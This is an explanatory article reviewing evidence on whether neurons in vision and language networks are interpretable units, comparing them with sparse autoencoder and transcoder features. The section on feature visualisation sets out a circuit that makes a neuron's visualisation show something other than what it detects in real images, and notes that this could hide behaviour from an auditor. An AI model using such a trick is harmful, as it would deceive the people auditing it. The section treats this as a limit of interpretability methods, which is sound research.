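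| Neurons deleted | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could therefore barely recognise ski resorts without these 20 neurons, but could recognise them almost as well as before when these were the only neurons left in the layer. The pattern held for other classes too. Deleting the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average.

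This is good evidence that the network depends on particular small groups of neurons, but it supports Claim B only for some concepts. The network identifies a ski resort by combining neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and no single neuron in the layer stands for the whole scene. It presumably uses the tree neuron for many other scenes. The neurons that were important to the most classes tended to match a labelled concept best. So a layer can have both a nearly local code for objects and a distributed code for the scenes they make up.

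Bau and colleagues also tested an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In a generator trained on photos of churches, they deleted the 20 neurons in one layer that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The pictures still looked realistic, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been.

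Switching on 20 door neurons added doors to buildings, in a size and style that fitted the building, but almost never to the sky or to a tree. These neurons influence whether the generator draws a door, but so do other parts of the network. Because the tests switched on 20 neurons together, they don't show what one neuron does alone. A neuron that matched windows in a kitchen generator was sometimes inactive when the picture contained a large window.

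In the kitchen generator, a middle layer had neurons for more objects and parts than any other layer. We would expect this if abstraction depends on the training target, because a generator's last layers have to produce pixels.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show that a trained network needs a neuron, but not that the network had to develop such a neuron in the first place. An office may stop working when its only accountant leaves, even though it could have shared the accounts among ten people from the start. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing how networks are trained. Training normally minimises a measure of classification error, and they added a term for selectivity:

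loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selective neurons, and a positive α rewards them. With α = 0, an 18-layer ResNet trained on 200 classes of small photos had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with α = 0, and it fell below that level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

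A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating a layer so that its selective directions no longer line up with neurons. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so training had not just moved the selectivity into other directions. In the last two, the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before. These are the layers where object neurons should appear according to the textbook account, and the networks may have kept class-selective directions there while the individual neurons became less selective.

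Even so, the result counts against the idea that good classification requires class-selective neurons. It does not contradict the ablation results for beds and ski resorts, which come from networks that had developed such neurons and depended on them. The result also has the same limits as the class selectivity index. A network with low class selectivity could still have neurons for wheels, fur or snow, since many classes share these features.

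### One neuron, three datasets

What a neuron seems to respond to depends on which inputs the researcher tries. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected top-activating sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. Neuron 221 in BERT's final layer seemed to respond to something different in three of these datasets, and the top sentences from any one of the three would have supported a confident label. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

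Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

The cause is similar to that in the earlier example of dogs, cars and cats in a two-neuron layer, where the top ten images along one direction were all cars. If the dataset had contained no cars, the same direction would have looked like a dog direction. BERT places sentences from the four datasets in largely separate regions, with similar sentences close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble one another, but which sentences these are depends on the dataset.

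Some neurons do track something consistently across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted 915 common words in each group. Within a single dataset, for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. However, a list of top sentences from one dataset is a poor way to find out what a neuron tracks.

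These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's residual stream, so the study doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally misleading. But the advice to test a label on several datasets also applies to MLP neurons.

### Feature visualisations that show something else

Feature visualisation avoids having to choose a dataset by generating an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. However, the neuron may respond to this image for different reasons than it responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a neuron's visualisation is unrelated to how it responds to photographs.

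Their method relies on a small detector, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The network also has a feather neuron, F, and a doughnut neuron, D. The researchers connect these to a new neuron, A, through two intermediate neurons, where k is a very large number:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. If k is 100 and a photo of a feather gives F a value of 8, A is also 8. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The visualisation program only generates synthetic images, so it produces a picture of a doughnut for a neuron that always responds to feathers in real photographs.

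Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of Inception v1 and could make the visualisations show anything they chose, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 almost the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor.

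Ordinary networks are not built this way, so the researchers also tested an unmodified Inception v1. They generated images for its output neurons, whose correct labels are known, and passed them back through the network. If the generated image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate the hidden layers much as cat photos do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were no more similar to those for cat photos than the activations for unrelated photos were. The similarity rose only in the last third. A generated image can therefore show that an output neuron responds to cats without showing how the network identifies a cat in a photograph.

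Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem is general. Suppose a neuron's highest possible activation is 1, for image P, and its lowest is 0, for image Q. One such neuron might be close to 0 for everything except P, and another close to 1 for everything except Q. Both would produce the same visualisations. Someone who sees only P and Q can't tell these neurons apart, so no method of predicting their activations for other images is guaranteed to do better than always guessing 0.5. The same holds if one knows that the function from images to activations is a neural network, or even that it always rises with its inputs.

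This result concerns the worst case, so visualisations of typical neurons may still be informative. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring a network, in combination with real images, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Gale and colleagues' work on AlexNet suggests similar caution. When people agreed on which object a hidden neuron's generated images showed, that object matched the class of the neuron's top-activating photo at most about a third of the time, compared with 95% for output neurons.

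### Descriptions written by language models

Large language models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 first receives pieces of text along with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron fires for. It then uses only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. According to OpenAI's shorter page, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the project covered all 307,200 neurons, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

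A high score turned out to be weak evidence that a description is right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, a level only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each description, they collected sentences containing words that fit it and other sentences containing words that activated the neuron.

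The neurons were active for 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, so they did not always fire for the concept described. One neuron described as responding to four-digit years was active for 1959 in one test sentence but not for 2003 in another. The neurons also fired for other words, since only 50% of the words that activated them fitted their descriptions. Randomly paired descriptions and neurons hardly ever matched, so the descriptions contained real information.

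The original score misses such errors because it uses only ten pieces of text, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not to "2001", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to both. If "2001" appears in one of every 1,000 texts, the five random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

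Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron stores the year, copying its activation from the first sentence into the second should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. They found no task in which changing one neuron had this kind of effect. Sets of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as random sets, except for descriptions that mentioned numbers. Sets chosen by directly measuring which neurons were active for the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

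A neuron that supplied 1% of the model's information about the year would fail this test even if its description were perfect. The result therefore shows that the model does not rely on any one of these neurons alone, which fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a fact usually depends on many neurons. A more basic problem is that the GPT-4 descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons belonged in the group.

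### Several descriptions for one neuron

One reason for the errors is that each neuron got a single description, although many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives each neuron five descriptions. It collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron is probably monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. OpenAI's project had marked one neuron near the end of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences and opinions, and the words "a" and "an".

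To test a description, the researchers had new texts written to fit it and measured how often such a text activated the neuron more than an ordinary text did. Chance is 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. Part of that score comes from choosing the best of five, because even the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65. Averaged over all five, the neuron's own descriptions scored 0.65 and borrowed ones scored 0.52. Many of the extra descriptions are therefore only slightly better than chance, and a list of five themes may make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is.

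Newer methods check and revise their descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into simple components, group them by meaning, and revise each description after comparing it with the neuron's real activations. These descriptions predicted activations significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass. *DUNE* (2026) splits the neuron itself into subunits, each with its own description. It split one neuron in a Gemma model into 24 subunits.

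*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as anything whose activation is a single number, so the same tests can compare these methods whether they describe neurons, directions or the features of sparse autoencoders. PRISM and NeuronScope score a description by how well it matches the neuron's activations. A high score therefore supports what the description says about when the neuron fires, but researchers still have to intervene on the neuron to learn whether the model uses it for any of the things described.

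## Neurons compared with features found by training

If a layer's neurons respond to mixtures of things, a researcher can train a second network to find better units in the layer's activity. Interpretability researchers have largely turned from neurons to these learned features in recent years. Comparing neurons with learned features is a stricter test than comparing them with the random directions of Claim C. Learned features also offer an alternative to Claim B, because abstract concepts might have their own directions but not their own neurons. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early, at least in the later layers of language models.

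### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder first computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights eᵢ determine what the feature responds to, and the constant bᵢ shifts its threshold. The decoder then multiplies each activation by the feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

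x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

In the version that Anthropic used for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive on any given input, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce it by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

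In the earlier example of dogs, cars and bananas in two neurons, a car puts the activation vector at (−0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. A feature that points exactly that way can rebuild the vector with a single activation of 1, which gives a penalty of λ. Features that point along the neurons' axes need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which give a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a smaller penalty, so training favours directions that often occur on their own in the layer's activations. An SAE can also have more features than the layer has neurons, such as three for two neurons or a million for a few thousand.

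Later designs replace the penalty with stricter rules. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

A transcoder imitates a computation instead of rewriting a vector. It receives the vector x that enters a transformer's feed-forward part and predicts what that part adds to the residual stream. Leaving out constants, the feed-forward part computes

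φ(k₁ · x)v₁ + φ(k₂ · x)v₂ + …

and the transcoder computes

ReLU(e₁ · x + b₁)d₁ + ReLU(e₂ · x + b₂)d₂ + …

An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, and each neuron has input weights k, a nonlinear function φ and an output vector v. A transcoder's output is a sum with one term per learned feature. Ye and colleagues point out that the two sums have the same form, so researchers can treat neurons as ready-made features and test them in the same way as learned ones. The transcoder's sum has many more terms, but only a few are active at once.

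Researchers expected learned features to replace neurons because of superposition, since a layer with more features than neurons needs a larger set of units.

### Evidence for learned features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The researchers chose the middle layer partly because they expected abstract features there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and each SAE reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

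Some of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek text, and in pictures, although the group had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the group held this feature at a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. At a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

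To compare features with neurons, the group took a random subset of the smallest SAE's features and calculated each one's correlation with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The group also inspected 50 neurons and 50 features by hand, and the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use the descriptions to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

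This comparison is somewhat uneven because the residual stream sums the output of every earlier layer, while a neuron belongs to one layer. If ten neurons spread across five layers each contribute to a concept, the concept can have a single direction in the stream but no single matching neuron, even if each of the ten is easy to interpret. A transcoder allows a fairer comparison because it approximates one layer.

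An earlier study by Colin and colleagues, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), used human participants to compare neurons with learned directions in a ResNet-50 image classifier. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler relative of the SAE. It approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as the product of two matrices, U and W, that have no negative entries. Each row of W is a direction, and U gives the amount of each direction in each image. For each of 80 neurons, they applied this method to the 300 images that activated the neuron most and picked the direction that was strongest in the most images.

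Participants did Zimmermann and colleagues' task, choosing which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating examples rather than the weakly activating ones. In the second of the three experiments, the researchers tried to draw both sets of examples from the same or similar categories. Otherwise, if all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, a participant could reject the new image with a monkey in it without working out what the neuron responds to. The third experiment added synthetic feature visualisations to the photographs.

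The analysis covered 393 participants. In all three experiments, they did significantly better with the learned directions than with the neurons, and the advantage grew with depth. Setting a direction to zero also lowered the network's class scores more than setting a neuron to zero did, and this difference was also larger in deeper layers.

The result on class scores is the weaker of the two, because a direction that combines many neurons can carry more of the layer's activity than one neuron can. The human results are also limited by the choice of directions, which all came from neurons' top images. They show that researchers can sort a neuron's top images into something more uniform, but they don't compare the layer's neurons with an independent set of features. ResNet-50's neurons may also be unusually hard to interpret because the network uses batch normalisation, which reduced the number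 of concepts with detectors when Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet. The study describes its measure as one of visual coherence and only a loose proxy for interpretability.

### Similar scores on a shared benchmark

Ye and colleagues tested neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests that other researchers had designed for SAEs. The table shows some results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Top 10 neurons" means only the ten most active neurons on each token keep their values.

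| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing measures how well a few units can classify texts, for example by sentiment. Automated interpretability scores a language model's descriptions of the units. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, is split across several features. The last test checks whether researchers can separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

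On sparse probing, neurons and the SAE both scored only slightly higher than a random network (the SAE by 0.048). Their similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good. On automated interpretability, the SAE's lead of 0.072 almost disappeared when only the top ten neurons counted. SAEs kept a clear lead in removing spurious correlations, but Ye and colleagues describe those scores as highly unstable.

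One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. Some units were conceptual, meaning that they respond to a topic or sentiment rather than a particular word. These were about equally common in each group, with 8 among the neurons, 9 among the top-10 neurons, 9 in the SAE and 11 in the transcoder. The transcoder had the fewest uninterpretable units, 23 compared with 36 for neurons and 35 for the SAE, but most of that difference came from units that respond to surface patterns. With only one judge and so few conceptual units, the comparison can rule out only a large difference.

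Most of the transcoder's features differed from the layer's neurons. When Ye and colleagues compared output vectors, 66% of the features had a cosine similarity below 0.3 to every neuron, and only 3.2% had one above 0.9 to any neuron. They could not tell whether the transcoder had split the neurons' mixed responses into simpler parts or had found features that the layer doesn't use.

### Why the place of measurement matters

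A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and the difference between the two scores measures how well it does. To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

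where m is the average score difference, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, in which case a complete circuit should leave a value near 0.

Earlier studies concluded that SAE features give much smaller circuits than neurons. But the "neurons" in those studies were coordinates of the feed-forward part's output, which the model computes by multiplying the hidden activations by a matrix of output weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons in each layer and 4,096 output coordinates. An active neuron adds a multiple of its output vector, which changes nearly all 4,096 coordinates a little. A circuit made of output coordinates may therefore need thousands of them to represent one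 neuron's contribution. The hidden neurons also form a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates.

When Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, which removed much of the gap between neurons and SAEs. The rest of the gap came from the method for choosing units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging over several steps between two inputs, such as "The parent" and "The parents". It is slow and often noisy. The group switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear functions with fixed multipliers for a given input and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

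This is strong evidence that the model's grammar depends on a small number of neurons, especially since the final tests used the original model rather than the simplified one. But it doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons is easy to interpret, since a neuron can matter for agreement and also for many unrelated things. A second experiment, on questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, comes closer to showing that neurons can be interpreted. The group found small sets of neurons for individual steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

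The same distinction affects how to read the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. One of its tests measures how well methods locate the variables a model uses. On that test, SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the model's hidden vectors, and a supervised method that searches for the best directions for a known variable beat both. This is a setback for SAEs, because coordinates without a privileged basis are an easy standard to beat. But those coordinates aren't MLP neurons, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons are good units. MIB also tests methods for finding circuits, and Arora and colleagues report that RelP did better on that test than any other attribution method.

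### Neurons hidden in transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They noticed that many features in trained transcoders are near-copies of single neurons and measured how common these copies are in each part of the network.

Neurons in the models they studied use a slightly more complicated formula than the one above. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, g and u, and its activation is σ(g)u, where σ(g) is close to g when g is large. If g is 3, the activation is about 6 when u is 2 and about −6 when u is −2. A neuron can therefore respond to one thing with positive activations and to another with negative activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count these as separate units. A strong positive activation requires both g and u to be high, so the neuron's effective input direction is the sum of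 its two sets of weights. A strong negative activation requires g to be high and u to be very negative, so the direction is the g weights minus the u weights.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. This threshold is strict, because two random directions in a stream with 2,560 coordinates typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The table shows the share of active features that were neuron features in 13 openly available transcoders, at the 0.7 threshold and averaged over each half of the layers. "Sparse" versions have fewer features active at once than "dense" versions.

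| Model | First half of layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparse | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, dense | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparse | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, dense | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% |
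| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |

The share was at least half in the later layers of seven transcoders, and it fell with depth in only two. In some models the rise was steeper than these averages show. In the sparse transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were almost absent from the earliest layers and became common around the middle.

Neuron features account for so much of the activity because they are active far more often than other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder for a layer of 10,240 neurons has about 262,000 features. With the 0.6 threshold, neuron features were 8.9% of the transcoder's features but accounted for 63.8% of activations, so each was active about 18 times as often as the average other feature. This also helps to reconcile the result with that of Ye and colleagues, who counted every feature equally. They also used a stricter threshold for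 a match and looked at a middle layer, where neuron features are only starting to become common.

To compare how coherent the units are, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten pieces of text that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then had it decide which unit an additional piece belonged to. Claude was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range. Neuron features are also active only about a third as often as the neurons they match, so a transcoder seems to keep a neuron's stronger, more coherent responses and drop many of the weaker ones.

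Learned features have a milder form of the same problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that even hand-picked features became less specific as their activation weakened. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the most interpretable SAE features kept high scores across their whole activation range, while the scores of other features dropped more sharply as activation weakened.

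### What neurons miss

Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting particular word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they picked the neuron or feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons.

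The neurons still carried information about the pairs. In the first layer, the best neuron ranked a text with the pair above one without it 89% of the time, and a combination of eight neurons did so 99% of the time. The model therefore represents the pair across several neurons, each of which responds more strongly to something else. This is indirect evidence of superposition, which Gurnee and colleagues also found in the Pythia models.

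The size of the advantage depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7% for features and 0.6% for neurons, but a transcoder with a plainer training method reached only 2.6%. The advantage also depends on how many neurons the model has. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into many groups and uses only a few groups for each token. It has about 92,000 neurons in each layer, and 20.1% of the best ones matched their word pair. This fits Voita and colleagues' proposal that a layer needs enough neurons before it can reserve some for specific words and phrases.

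On 113 classification tasks with broader categories, including sentiment, toxicity and language, however, the best single neuron did better than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models. Its lead ranged from 0.011 to 0.071 across the models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. There were usually many times more transcoder features than neurons to choose from, which makes the neurons' lead harder to attribute to chance.

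### Does the model use the other features?

In many transcoders, more than 90% of the features match no neuron. These unmatched features could be real features that the layer represents with combinations of neurons, or they could be artifacts of the transcoder's training. Shabalin and Piotrowski found three signs that many are artifacts.

One comparison uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each of a layer's output coordinates changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

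The researchers also tested whether features recur by training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons provide when each neuron's positive and negative signs are counted separately. Features that matched a neuron had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions, while those that matched no neuron had often moved only part of the way.

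The last two results come from TopK transcoders and don't carry over well to JumpReLU transcoders. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of its active features had also moved far from their starting points. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these recurring features. Some may be real features that no single neuron represents, which would be a good reason to keep using transcoders.

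Shabalin and Piotrowski's case studies give mixed evidence on whether trained features represent concepts better than neurons do. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching neuron features in transcoders, and removing these features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. But when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also responded to other things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

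They also accept that learned features score higher than neurons on standard interpretability tests, and say their results explain this gap but do not close it. Their tests were all automatic, with no systematic human evaluation, and mainly covered strong activations in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Within those limits, the results support Claim C for MLP neurons. Training could have produced features in any direction, but it repeatedly produced directions close to neurons, which random directions almost never are.

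### What this adds about depth

In most of these language models, later neurons are closer than early ones to the units that a sparse method selects by itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may each respond to a larger number of unrelated things, which would make them less useful as targets for the transcoder. Voita and colleagues' proposal implies the reverse, that later neurons each have more meanings. But the two studies examined different models and measured different things, and an early layer could contain both neurons that detect single words and many neurons that respond to a mix of things.

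The trend is also the opposite of the one in ResNet-50, where the advantage of learned directions over neurons grew with depth. The two studies differ in the kind of network they used, how they found directions and how they measured success. So there is no general rule that neurons become better or worse units with depth.

The transcoder results also do not show that late neurons are more abstract, since a neuron feature can depend on surface details. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for a token's position within a line of text tracked single neurons. Each was most active at a certain number of characters from the start of the line, a very regular property, but one that changes with the layout. A late neuron in Gemma 3 27B responded to apologies and raised the scores of "apologize", "apology" and "apologies". It may represent the idea of apologising, a set of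 related words that come next, or both. The rising share of neuron features is therefore evidence about Claims B and C in late layers, but not about Claim A.

### Comparing SAEs with partly random ones

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs produce features with good descriptions even when the language model has random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead.

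The first test used artificial data built from known directions. Each vector had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance. But three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common, while the TopK design recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a layer uses, though the TopK result shows that an SAE can find the true directions when all are equally common.

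The group then trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, including three restricted versions. The first froze the feature directions at random values. The second froze the encoder weights at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. The third, "soft-frozen" version let the feature directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

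The soft-frozen version came close to an ordinary SAE. It scored about 0.87 for interpretability, compared with the ordinary SAE's 0.90, and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.72. In a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

This version is only partly random, however. When a direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, training can still determine 36% of its squared length, which is a lot in a space where random directions are almost at right angles. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse in some tests. They reproduced about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same design, and scored about 0.6 for editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.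 So training improves SAEs, but the usual tests measure only part of the improvement.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. The criticism weakens the original case for replacing neurons, which relied partly on high interpretability scores. But it equally weakens the argument that neurons are as good because they score the same on those tests. The results on circuits and recurring features are less affected because they don't depend on whether a description sounds right. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders.

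### Training networks to have readable neurons

All of these methods analyse a network after training. Another approach changes the training so that the neurons themselves become easier to interpret. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups such methods under "interpretability by design" and distinguishes those that limit active features from those that limit weights.

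Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. On simple tasks in computer code, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they found small circuits whose neurons had clear roles. However, networks with fewer nonzero weights were less capable, and the group found it difficult to keep larger networks interpretable. The results show that a network can perform these tasks with interpretable neurons, but not that ordinary networks do so.

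*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that instead lets only a small number of neurons be active at once. GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons and used each description to judge which new texts activated that neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, which is 43% better than for an ordinary network with the same prediction error. The ordinary network's score must therefore have been about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two networks predicted text equally well, so the ordinary one's hard-to-describe neurons were not necessary for that performance.

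The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One in the first layer responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", one in the third to the moral at the end of a story, and one in the fifth to loud noises. Most people would rank the moral of a story as more abstract than a loud noise, but its neuron is two layers earlier. Three neurons are too few to show a trend with depth, and the average score doesn't separate early layers from late ones.
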